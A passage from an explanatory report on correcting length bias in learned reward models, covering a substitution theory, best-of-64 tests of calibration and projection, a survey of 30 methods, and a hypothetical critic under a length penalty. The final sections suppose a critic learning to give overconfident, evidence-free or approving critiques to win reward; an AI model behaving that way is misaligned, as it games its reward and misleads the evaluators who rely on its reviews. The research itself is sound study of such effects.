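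Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every difference between rewards, each comparison still has the same winner, but the policy trains as if the KL penalty coefficient β had doubled. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the rewards before and after a correction.

### Measurements that do distinguish them

A second theorem shows that comparing the two trained policies' outputs on average quality and on the average level of each irrelevant feature is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these quantities. In practice, the quantities are hard to measure. If developers could easily measure true quality, they would probably not need a learned reward. They also can't track a feature they haven't thought of, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that such a test can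 rule out substitution only among the features it covers. Averages can also hide a change, for example if a policy becomes more confident on some questions and less confident on others.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, starting from two or more different policies, and using a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria. Best-of-N can replace full training as a check that uses less compute.

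If quality falls, they suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. If one of these beats the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information carried by the feature. This would help with the 400-word and 200-word critiques discussed earlier, where the right correction depended on how much of the link between length and reward came from real content.

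### Best-of-N tests of two published corrections

The best-of-64 comparison of calibration and projection, described earlier, shows how a test-set statistic can mislead. Calibration, the method of Huang and colleagues, almost removed the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those calibration had very different effects. In the table, a win rate below 50% means that calibration led to worse choices than the uncorrected reward.

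| Reward model | Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts, before → after | Length-adjusted win rate | Correlation within mathematics questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 → 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.30 → 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 48.7% | 0.03 → 0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.02 → 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01 → 0.13 |
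| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02 → 0.07 |

On AlpacaEval, all four recent reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, though three had favoured longer ones before. On the mathematics questions, the same method left all five favouring longer answers.

Lamparth and colleagues count the two win rates significantly below 50% as failures that would have passed as successes if judged by the pooled correlation. Both losses are small, at less than two percentage points each. The evaluation method may also have contributed to them, because length-adjusted win rates don't completely remove the effect of length. In one study they cite, changing only how long a model was told to make its responses moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

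The correlation within prompts did not predict well whether a model's choices would improve either. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B developed the strongest preference for short answers, yet its choices improved. AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices got worse, even though the projection method in *One Bias After Another* brought its correlation within prompts almost to zero. Developers therefore need to check the quality of the selected answers, whichever correlation they use.

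These tests don't show substitution, because the researchers didn't measure confidence or any other feature of the selected answers. Overcorrection could equally explain the failures. The researchers also used calibration at only one strength, so a weaker version might have done better. Three of them, Lamparth, Daniel Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped develop the projection method, which did better than calibration on average.

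### A survey of 30 published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, most of them about length:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, calibration and projection, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 tests.
- Twelve reported better outputs from the corrected policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect or substitution. They include ODIN, causal regularisation and the fitted curve that Zhao and colleagues used during training.
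- The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's outputs.

None of the papers reported everything needed to establish success, and none measured the trained policy's confidence. The methods may still have worked. Most of the papers appeared before anyone had proposed this standard, and better outputs are still good evidence for a method.

One of the five is the length term that Park and colleagues added to direct preference training. It did well in their comparisons of policies with equal length, but in one summarisation setting it lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues described the fall as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither calculation accounts for variation between runs.

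### What a length penalty might do to a critic

None of these experiments trained a critic, so any conclusion about critics is an inference. The theory does not depend on the kind of text, but the features at risk would be different for critiques.

Suppose a critic writes, "The sample may be too small to support this claim, unless the effect is as large as in the pilot study." Under a length penalty, the critic might learn to write, "The sample is too small." This sounds more certain, but it is wrong if the effect is that large. An evaluator with little time would be more likely to accept the shorter version, and a reviser might weaken a sound claim in response.

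A critic could also shorten its critique by leaving out evidence or by approving the work. The Reddit analysis gives some reason to expect approval, since the responses that endorsed the author were shorter. The spelling test is closer to a critic's job because the model had to search a text for a fault. The model's failures on that test suggest that penalising the length of a critic's reasoning could make the critic check less carefully. A short critique with no objections would then be even weaker evidence that the work is sound.

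How the critic changes would depend on the rest of its reward. An AI judge that gives higher scores to confident writing would encourage the blunt version of the criticism. PaperCritic's reward, which checks whether each point is sound, would penalise that version if the judge detected the error. It might still favour brief requests for more evidence, because they are hard to get wrong.

Since critiques get longer when they make more correct points, a length penalty would also remove part of the reward for finding faults.

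To test this, a developer could train critics from the same starting model with several length penalties, including zero, and have them review work with planted faults. Precision and recall would show whether the critics still found the faults, and refinement gain would show whether their advice still helped. The developer should also count how often each critic gives evidence or qualifies a claim. A critic could drop the explanations that a human author needs without losing precision or recall, and a strong AI reviser might manage without them.
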